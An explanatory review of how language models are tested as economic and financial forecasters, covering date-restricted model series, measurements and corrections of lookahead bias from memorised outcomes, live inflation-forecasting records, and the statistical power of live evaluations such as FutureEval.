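There are three main series of language models trained only on text up to a chosen year. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents the Point-in-Time models, and *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DatedGPT, which first appeared in March 2026.

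| | ChronoGPT | Point-in-Time | DatedGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 4 billion (largest version) | 1.3 billion |
| Cutoff years | 1999 to 2024 | 2013 to 2024 | 2013 to 2024 |
| Training text | Dated web pages, news and scientific papers | Web pages (FineWeb) | Web pages (FineWeb-Edu) |
| Tokens | About 70 billion for the first model | 1 trillion for the whole series | About 100 billion for each model |
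| Each new year | Continues from the previous model | Continues from the previous model | Starts from scratch |

Training a model only on text up to a chosen year requires a date for every text. Yan and colleagues use FineWeb, a public collection of web pages copied since 2013 by a program called a crawler, and filter it by the date the crawler saved each page. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but this error is harmless because the copy can't describe anything that happened after it was saved.

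Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of processor time to train each model from scratch. Continuing from the previous year's model takes less computation, but each later model has then trained for longer, so it may perform better because of the extra training rather than its later cutoff.

To make a model answer questions, developers train it further on examples of instructions and answers. Most of these examples were written recently, so they can introduce knowledge from after the chosen year. For the chat version of ChronoGPT, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 screen the examples. They kept about 425,000 that it labelled, with full confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999. They acknowledge that this screen is imperfect.

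Yan and colleagues instead had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write roughly 60,000 questions and answers from each year's documents. The model could use only words from the document and connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This keeps out later names and facts, although the model's training on later text could still have led it to favour details that became important afterwards.

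### Last year's model and the newest model read the same headlines

Yan and colleagues tested the models on 61,290 sets of headlines from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company on one day. They asked the models whether the news was good, neutral or bad for the company's share price and scored the answers +1, 0 or −1. In the clean test, the previous year's model judged each set, so the 2019 model judged the news of 2020. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model judged every set, although its training text covered most of what happened after the headlines appeared.

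A regression then separates the clean signal from the extra one. If sᶠ is the clean model's score and sᵇ is the newest model's score for the same headline, then

next-day return = β₁sᶠ + β₂(sᵇ − sᶠ) + company and date effects + error

If the 2019 model rates a 2020 headline neutral and the 2024 model rates it good, sᶠ is 0 and the difference is 1. If such differences were unrelated to returns, β₂ would be zero. Yan and colleagues multiply β₂ by the standard deviation of the difference and call the result the lookahead premium.

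The table gives all effects in basis points of next-day return per standard deviation.

| Model | Clean score alone | Newest model's score alone | Lookahead premium | t-statistic of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-Time, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 10.98 |
| Point-in-Time, instruction-trained | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 3.99 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 3.13 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-trained | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 10.65 |
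| ChronoGPT, base | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | 0.90 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-trained | 5.8 | Not significant | Not significant | 1.51 |

The clean models could therefore predict returns to some extent, and the newest model did better in the two larger or newer families. ChronoGPT forecast poorly in both tests, so its results are weak evidence about hindsight.

### A premium of 40 points is not an inflation of 40 points

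Hindsight raised the measured effect by less than the premium of 40.1 basis points. For the Point-in-Time base model, replacing the clean scores with the newest model's raised the effect from 29.6 to 32.7, or by about 10%. For the instruction-trained DatedGPT, the increase was about 17%. The premium is larger because it measures how well disagreements between the two models predict returns, and the models often disagreed.

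A positive premium doesn't prove hindsight either. Rearranging the regression gives

β₁sᶠ + β₂(sᵇ − sᶠ) = (β₁ − β₂)sᶠ + β₂sᵇ

so β₂ is the weight on the newest model's score when the regression also includes the clean score. Two clean models that made different mistakes would probably both get positive weights, just as two analysts' average forecast is often better than either forecast alone. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the clean Point-in-Time score a weight of about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the newest model's. With the roles reversed, the clean model would therefore earn a "premium" of about 20 basis points over the newest one, and hindsight can't explain that. Yan and colleagues could check how much of the premium is due to hindsight by computing it for two clean models, for example those from one and two years before each headline.

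Some of the newest model's advantage may also come from information that a forecaster could fairly have used on the day of the headline. For a headline from November 2020, the 2019 model's training data lacks more than ten months of news and never mentions COVID-19. A forecaster at the time would have known about the pandemic, and the 2024 model's training data covers it.

Yan and colleagues consider differences in training quality an unlikely explanation, because they gave every DatedGPT model the same amount of training and the clean Point-in-Time models performed steadily after 2014. But later web text seems to produce slightly better models. The instruction-trained DatedGPT models' average score on seven language tests rises from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model.

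Kelly and colleagues found no clear benefit from hindsight when they used the same Point-in-Time models to build portfolios from news. They turned news from 2014 to May 2020 into embeddings, fitted portfolio weights to past returns, and traded monthly. The clean models' portfolios did about as well as the final model's. The clean instruction-trained version earned 11.3% a year that the contaminated version's returns didn't explain, while the contaminated version earned 4.5% a year that the clean version's returns didn't explain.

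He and colleagues had also found the bias modest. Their portfolios' Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was 4.80 with ChronoBERT, a smaller dated model related to ChronoGPT, and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, which was not a significant difference. Both studies used embeddings, whereas DatedGPT judged each headline directly, which may let memory of the event affect the answer more easily.

### Checking that no later text slipped in

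A dated model is only as clean as the dates on its training text. Yan and colleagues checked theirs with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

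They measured the perplexity of company headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the 2020 model, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and then rose steadily, and they report the same pattern at every other model's cutoff. Later headlines contain new names and events, so they should be harder to predict. If the 2020 model's training data had included a lot of text from 2021 and 2022, the rise should have started later. But each point on the curve is an average over many headlines, so a few leaked pages about one company's profits would hardly change it.

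He and colleagues tested each chat version of ChronoGPT on specific facts by having it complete a list of US presidents. The models named the right winner in 67 of 83 cases for elections up to their cutoff year and never for later ones. This test would expose an obvious leak, but a weak model can name the wrong winner even when the answer was in its training data. The 2016 version, for example, failed to name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008.

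Later text can get into the training data through wrong dates or through edits to old pages. He et al. give the example of printed documents scanned years later, for which the software may record the wrong publication date. With edited pages, if a developer downloads a web page in 2020 and files it under its original date of 2005, the model for 2005 is also trained on any text added in between. Filtering by the crawl date avoids this, because that is the date of the saved copy rather than the original page.

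### Too weak to certify a leading model

The main objection to dated models is that they are far weaker than the models people want to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the 2024 version of DatedGPT scores 23.7%, about the same as guessing. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model from 2025, scores 78%. A leading model might therefore forecast well without hindsight even if DatedGPT forecasts badly.

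Kelly and colleagues argue that these models perform worse mostly because of their smaller scale, and that avoiding hindsight reduces performance very little. Their results support this only in part. Their largest model nearly matches Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size, on everyday physical reasoning (78.9% against 80.0%), but it scores far lower on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, also point out that developers train current models on trillions of tokens, many of them collected recently, so there may not be enough old text to train a historical model of the same quality.

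Yan and colleagues reply that they don't mean to replace the leading models. A series lets them compare models that share a design and differ mainly in their cutoff, so they can measure how much hindsight improves performance within one family, which is impossible with a single model that has already seen the results. But the estimate may not apply to other families. Larger models tend to recall more, as Kotawala found with market returns, so an estimate from models with 1.3 billion parameters may be too low for a much larger model.

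A dated model can still provide a minimum. In a trading test by He and colleagues, the chat version of ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while the best conventional model they compared had 1.76. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns survives without leakage. The rest could come from hindsight or from the other model's greater skill. (The 54% is an estimate from one sample of returns, so the true minimum could be lower.)

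### Steering a large model with two small ones

Retraining a leading model for every cutoff date would cost too much, so some researchers try to correct an existing model's answers as it generates them. Merchant and Levy do this with two small models, one trained further on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep.

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score called a logit for every possible token, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The method, which they call divergence decoding, works as follows:

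1. Give all three models the same text.
2. For each possible next token, subtract the "forget" model's logit from the "keep" model's logit.
3. Multiply the difference by a chosen strength α and add it to the large model's logit.
4. Convert the adjusted logits into probabilities, pick a token, and repeat.

In terms of probabilities, this gives

adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

where P, q and p are the probabilities from the large model, the "keep" model and the "forget" model. A variant simply bans the tokens that the "forget" model favours most compared with the "keep" model.

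Suppose an evaluator asks which company a drug maker might buy next year, and only two names are possible. These probabilities are invented:

| Candidate | Large model | "Forget" model | "Keep" model | Adjusted, α = 1 | Adjusted, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company it really bought | 80% | 60% | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| Another company | 20% | 40% | 90% | 77% | 98% |

Merchant and Levy tested their methods on real mergers, starting with 294 large American ones from 2010 to 2024. They kept the 41 that Gemma-3-27B reliably remembered but the smaller Gemma-3-4B did not. They split these into two sets, trained one copy of the small model on each, and asked the large model, as if it were an earlier date, which companies a buyer might consider. They treated each set in turn as the one to forget, and the large model then named the real targets from that set significantly less often. Its MMLU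 score hardly changed with the main method (from 77.9% to 77.6%) and fell to 75.1% with the variant.

This shows that the method can hide a known list of facts, but a backtest has to exclude everything learned after a date, including news that only hints at the result. The method may also suppress answers that would have been sensible guesses beforehand. Merchant and Levy's other financial test reduced the influence of older information instead, making Gemma give less weight to two airlines' performance in 2014 to 2016, relative to 2022 to 2024, when it picked shares. The correction changed its picks as intended, but neither test measured whether a backtest became a better guide to later forecasts.

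The small models also have to phrase their answers like the large one. If the large model is about to write a company's name where a small model would most likely write a bullet point, the difference between the small models' logits is mostly noise.

### Making the model remember, then subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use only the large model itself. Their method, FinCAD, compares its answer to a trading question with what it says when a prompt encourages it to remember:

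1. An automatic search tries out instructions on up to 200 past share-price moves and keeps the one that makes the model recall their direction best.
2. For each trading decision, the model receives one prompt with the financial data and another with only this instruction, the task, the company and the date.
3. The program combines the two sets of logits before choosing each token:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the data − α × logit from memory

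The strength α depends on the company and the date. To set it, the program has the model complete a sentence such as "After 1 March 2018, Apple stock went" and compares the probabilities of "up" and "down". It converts them into an uncertainty H, which is 0 if the model is sure and 1 if it is evenly split. Then, up to a fixed maximum,

α = α_max × min(1, σ / σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H) / Δ)

H̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the model's uncertainty for that company on twelve past dates, and σ_ref and Δ are scaling constants for the model. If the model predicts that Apple will rise with the same confidence on every date, σ is small and so is the correction, because this looks like a general bias toward Apple. If its confidence is unusually high on one date, the correction is strong, because the model may have memorized what happened on that date.

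Li and colleagues had five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trade five well-known stocks using price summaries, starting with $100,000 for each stock. The table shows how much money one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, had at the end of the 2010–2020 test, in thousands of dollars.

| Share | Buying and holding | Model without correction | Model with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
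| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

The correction reduced the final amounts by an average of 45%. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, the correction left three of the five results unchanged and slightly improved the other two. Removing memory should produce this pattern. But in the 2010–2020 test, even the uncorrected model ended with less on every share than a buy-and-hold investor, so there was little sign that memory had helped it trade. All five shares rose enormously, so any change that made the model hold less of them would also have lowered its returns.

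A better test is whether FinCAD brings the backtest's ranking of models closer to their ranking on new data. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios from trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, first in 2010–2020 and then in 2025. Across all possible groups of seven models, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.779 without FinCAD and 0.846 with it. Hiding the names lowered the correlation to 0.547, and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.482. However, the improvement from FinCAD is small and disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The comparison also uses only one year of new data and one run per model.

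### Is the knowledge gone?

Neither method changes the large model's parameters, so the knowledge is still there. Both change only how likely it is to affect the answer. Li and colleagues say their correction is partial and that memory may remain if their prompt doesn't bring it out. Memory could also remain with divergence decoding if the "forget" model hasn't learned the relevant facts.

For a backtest, suppressing the model's knowledge of later events would be enough if its forecasts then matched those of a model that had never had that knowledge. But too much suppression also makes the forecast depend on the outcome. Suppose a model gives a share a 60% chance of rising, without any influence from its memory of what happened. If the memory prompt gives 90% for "up" and α is 1, FinCAD's formula changes the forecast to 20%. The remembered outcome has now pushed the forecast in the opposite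 direction, and a resulting drop in trading profit would still look like a successful correction.

To find the right strength for a correction, an evaluator needs to know what a clean model would have answered. In one test, on a general benchmark for forgetting news articles, Merchant and Levy compared their corrected model with one retrained without those articles. Neither paper made such a comparison for financial forecasts. An evaluator could do so at a small scale with a dated series, by applying a correction to the 2024 version of DatedGPT and checking whether its forecasts for 2016 move closer to those of the 2015 version.

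## ChatGPT's inflation forecasts recorded in real time

If an evaluator records a model's forecasts before the results exist, the model has no memory of those results to suppress or subtract. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports US inflation forecasts recorded this way. It also reports a backtest of the same model with nearly the same prompt, which shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge.

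### A forecast every hour for over a year

The project, set up in April 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, without internet access. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, a program prompted the model every hour to forecast year-over-year consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. Each prompt included the date and time and an instruction not to use later information. In its first answer, the model forecast 2.9% for May 2024 and 2.3% for May 2025.

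For the backtest, they sent the prompt again in October 2025 with false dates from 1 January 2019 to 30 April 2024. Apart from the dates, they changed only the example that showed the model how to format its answer. The live prompt's example, "Jan2024: 3.2%", would have given a forecaster in 2019 a hint about the future, so they replaced it with 2.0% for December 2018. They concede that the model may have treated the example as data. In the live test, it was the only inflation figure the model received.

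The main benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's daily nowcast, which estimates the current month's inflation before the government publishes the figure. Alam and colleagues averaged each month's forecasts and compared the averages with inflation figures as they stood in August 2025. They took April 2023 as the training cutoff.

| | Backtest before the cutoff | Backtest after the cutoff | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
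| Period | January 2019 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Mean squared error, ChatGPT | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT's error relative to the Cleveland Fed's | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Months with the wrong direction, ChatGPT | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Months with the wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

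Before the cutoff, ChatGPT followed the large swings in inflation, and its squared error was about twice the Cleveland Fed's. In the live test, its squared error was seven times the Cleveland Fed's, and it got the direction of the monthly change wrong more often than right. Alam and colleagues conclude that the backtest drastically overstated ChatGPT's accuracy.

The ratio exaggerates the contrast. Inflation was much calmer in the live period, so both forecasters' errors fell, and the Cleveland Fed's fell proportionally more. The difference between their errors shrank, with ChatGPT 0.119 worse than the Cleveland Fed in the backtest before the cutoff and 0.069 worse in the live test. The direction forecasts are better evidence. ChatGPT got the direction wrong in 12 of 50 months before the cutoff and 15 of 25 after it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The Cleveland Fed got only 3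 of those 25 wrong, so the later months were not unusually hard for a forecaster with current data.

### How much was memory?

ChatGPT lacked current data, which is a severe handicap in forecasting year-over-year inflation because that figure combines twelve monthly price changes. Once the government has published April's figures, a forecaster predicting May's inflation already knows eleven of the twelve changes and has to estimate only the last. If GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, it included none of the twelve for any month in the live test. The model's forecasts would then have been much less accurate than the Cleveland Fed's even if it had never memorised a result.

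For months before the training cutoff, ChatGPT's training data included the earlier price changes, which a forecaster at the time could fairly have used. The backtest nowcasts followed actual inflation with a slight lag, as forecasts based on the latest published figures would. A model that reproduced the target month's figure from its training data would show no lag and should have beaten the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts. Much of the apparent skill in the backtest nowcasts may therefore have come from information that was available at the time.

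Missing information also explains why the live forecasts were stale. The model's forecasts for the next twelve months started at about the same level and followed nearly parallel lines, no matter when it made them. The live prompts differed only in their dates, so they gave the model no news that could change its forecasts.

The longer backtest forecasts contain clearer signs of hindsight. With a pretended date in May 2021, 17.5% of the forecasts for May 2022 were exactly 8.6%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. Actual inflation was 8.53% in the data Alam and colleagues used, and newspapers reported a headline figure of 8.6% in June 2022. An evaluator who looked only at monthly averages could easily have missed the leaked forecasts. If the other forecasts averaged 3%, the leaked ones would have raised the average to about 4%, which looks like an ordinary forecast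 from someone worried about inflation.

So both memory and missing information contributed, but the study can't show in what proportion. Alam and colleagues also added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, which made the forecasts move more but not necessarily become more accurate. They give no figures for this test, and the search results may not have included the latest price data. A more informative test would put the last twelve published monthly changes into every prompt, in both the backtest and the live test. If ChatGPT still did much better before the cutoff, missing price data could no longer explain the difference.

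Live results for models with web search suggest that current information matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues had four models make hourly nowcasts of 16 US statistics published between December 2025 and May 2026. They compared the nowcasts with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, using a score that gives more weight to statistics that move share prices. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the economists, and 1 means its nowcasts were perfect. GPT-5 roughly tied with the economists at 0.004, and the other three models scored somewhat below 0.

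But GPT-5 is also a much newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, and inflation forecasts remained weak. Zhao and colleagues simulated hourly bets on prediction markets based on each forecaster's nowcasts. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's specialised inflation model and the economists' consensus earned more than all four language models, despite the language models' access to the web.

### No result to remember or look up

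In a live test, the model can't have memorised the result, a search engine can't return it, and the evaluator can't choose questions according to how they turned out. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff, which can be unclear. OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff as April 2023 when it announced the model, but later listed it as December 2023 in its documentation. A backtest on the months in between could be contaminated, depending on which date is right.

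For a model without web access, a backtest on results from well after the training cutoff should be about as free of contamination as a live test. ChatGPT did badly in both. If a model can search the web, its forecasts need to be recorded before the results are published. When Zhao and colleagues let their models keep nowcasting for five days after a statistic came out, the nowcasts jumped to the published value.

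A model that forecasts in real time can still copy other people's forecasts. Zhao and colleagues ran three checks for this and found no evidence that their models copied the economists' forecasts or the Federal Reserve's nowcasts.

Selective reporting can also spoil a live test. Suppose a researcher runs 20 worthless trading strategies and reports only the best one. If their returns are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) recommends recording every attempt and adjusting the result for the number of attempts. It also shows that this adjustment doesn't detect leaks. A strategy that used contaminated information passed easily, with an impossibly high Sharpe ratio of 35. A researcher therefore needs clean data as well as a full record of every attempt. Alam and colleagues have published all their live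 prompts and answers.

### Sixty-five years of monthly forecasts

The difficulty with live tests in economics is that results arrive slowly. Suppose a model can predict whether a monthly statistic will rise or fall 55% of the time, and an evaluator wants to distinguish it from a coin toss. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of forecasts needed is approximately

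n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the model's true hit rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For p = 0.55, n is about 780. By chance alone, a coin would get 390 of these right, give or take 27, while the model would average 429.

| True hit rate | Independent forecasts needed | Years of a monthly statistic | Years of a quarterly statistic |
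|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 65 | 195 |
| 60% | 194 | 16 | 49 |
| 70% | 47 | 4 | 12 |

A few years of results could show skill only if the forecaster were very good. Forecasts of the inflation rate itself contain more information than forecasts of its direction, so showing skill can take fewer of them, but a year or two of monthly data is still very little.

The arithmetic for trading is similar. The t-statistic of a strategy's average return is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years:

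t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then, the measured value would fall below 2 by chance about half the time. For 80% power, the test would need about 31 years. Trading every hour doesn't shorten this much, because more frequent measurement improves the estimate of a strategy's volatility but hardly improves the estimate of its average return.

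The formula assumes that returns are independent over time. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), a test of AI-managed commodity funds, notes that annual Sharpe ratios calculated from shorter periods can mislead if one period's return helps to predict the next.

### Ten thousand forecasts, fourteen months

Alam and colleagues' hourly schedule allowed for almost 10,000 live queries, but these covered only 14 monthly inflation figures. Their data ended in June 2025, so only the year-ahead forecasts made in May and June 2024 had a result to compare with.

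Those two results also overlap, because the years to May and June 2025 share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes. A shock that makes one forecast wrong will probably make the other wrong too. Scoring 120 consecutive monthly forecasts of this kind would give 120 results from only about eleven separate years.

Zhao and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but these covered 16 statistics over five months, so there are at most about 80 outcomes to score them against. One of their betting charts includes 1,423 hourly bets by GPT-5 on GDP growth in a single quarter. The bets show how GPT-5's nowcast compared with the market price over time, but they were all settled by the same GDP figure.

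Testing many companies at once has a related problem, because their shares tend to rise and fall together. If n forecasts are each right or wrong with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 100 shares and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Even with thousands of shares, it never exceeds five. Asking which shares will beat the market, instead of which will rise, removes much of this correlation, but companies in the same industry still share good and bad news.

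A short live test may also cover only one set of economic conditions. Inflation was fairly stable throughout Alam and colleagues' live period, so the results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would have handled a surge like that of 2021 and 2022. *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) found that information extracted by a language model helped a trading program when markets were stable but hurt its performance after a macroeconomic shock. That test was also short, at 120 days, and its five runs of the program had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in Sharpe ratio. More runs would average out randomness in the program but wouldn't add market days.

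The evaluator also has to decide in advance which version of the data counts as the result. A forecast of 8.6% for May 2022 matches the headline figure exactly but misses the later seasonally adjusted figure by 0.07 points. A GDP revision can change whether growth passed a threshold, and waiting for the final figure can add years to a test.

Companies regularly retire commercial models and move customers to newer ones, so the model may no longer be available by the time enough results arrive. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open model, but a finding in 2091 that a model from 2026 was right 55% of the time would interest few people. The alternative is to test a forecasting system and let its operators replace the model inside it. The record can then grow for many years, but it no longer measures any one model's accuracy.

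### Why a short check after the cutoff isn't enough

Many researchers base their main result on a long backtest and add a few months of data from after the training cutoff as a "robustness check". If accuracy is about the same in both periods, they conclude that the model's memory didn't affect the result. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject this reasoning because such a small later sample usually can't reveal even a large difference in accuracy.

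Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of a statistic in 60% of 400 months before its cutoff, but would be right only half the time if it had not memorised some of the results. With 12 months of later data, the chance of finding a significant drop is only about 10%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 370 months of later data, or 31 years. A researcher who finds "no significant difference" after one year has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on memory.

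Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the later data the main analysis if there is enough of it to be informative. If there isn't, they argue, comparing the two periods can't separate skill from memory. This problem applies mainly when the comparison finds little or no drop in accuracy, because a small sample can still reveal a very large drop. For example, 25 months were enough to show that ChatGPT had become much worse at predicting the direction of inflation. Researchers with only a short later period could report the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, which would show how much memory might still be raising the earlier scores.

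### Live tests of trading are rare and short

In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on language models as traders, 75 of which included a trading test. Only 6 of those tests were live, and another 14 used historical data from after the model's cutoff. The median test lasted 12 months, and about a quarter lasted six months or less.

In 51 papers, the test period overlapped or may have overlapped with the model's training data. Only one of these papers adequately controlled for memory. Some of the 51 tests may still be uncontaminated, because 29 of the papers didn't give enough information to tell. The papers came from one curated collection, and language models coded them, although a program checked that every quotation the models relied on was real.

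Over a 12-month test, the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio. Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. For a test of median length, the typical headline result would therefore be borderline significant, before adjusting for discarded strategies. Eleven of the thirteen papers deducted trading costs, but half of all the trading tests in the audit did not.

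*LiveTradeBench* (2025), one of the larger live tests, had 21 language models trade US shares and Polymarket contracts for 50 days. Models with high scores on LMArena, a popular general ranking, did not necessarily trade better. However, 50 days are far too few to establish which model trades best. Even if all 50 were trading days, a strategy would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2. The models also traded in the same market over the same days, so their results are not independent.

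Zhao and colleagues ran a second live test in July and August 2026 to compare ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team of agents, in which one did research and another checked it, scored 0.020, while a single agent scored −0.080. The team correctly predicted whether a statistic would come in above or below the economists' forecast 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single agent. With 16 statistics over two months, that difference is perhaps five releases. The team also predicted smaller surprises, which made its errors smaller when it got the direction wrong. The team's advantage may well be real, but confirming it would take many more releases.

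### FutureEval: many questions at once

Live evaluation works much better when an evaluator can ask about many different events. Besides ForecastBench, the best-known example is FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. To keep lucky bots from getting an unfair advantage, it chose those ten by their results on the questions the professionals had not answered.

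The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
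| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Over two years, these tournaments showed that professionals were clearly better than the best bots in mid-2025 and that the bots had almost caught up by 2026. A backtest would have been less convincing, because critics could have attributed the bots' improvement to newer training data. The result depends on combining good bots, though. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking.

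The tournaments can detect a gap of 20 points with about 90 questions, but they can't show which side is now slightly better. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If results keep varying as much from question to question, it would take about 1,650 shared questions to detect a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power, and almost 40,000 to detect one of 0.26 points. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another live benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about AI agents and prediction markets. It would need between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect the small differences in its simulations.

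FutureEval's questions also cover 17 subjects, and economics and business together are only one of them. Even if 20 of the 99 shared questions in spring had been about the economy, the uncertainty on those 20 would have been about ±8.5 points. We could then detect a gap as large as the one in 2025, but we couldn't tell whether the bots now match professionals on economic questions.
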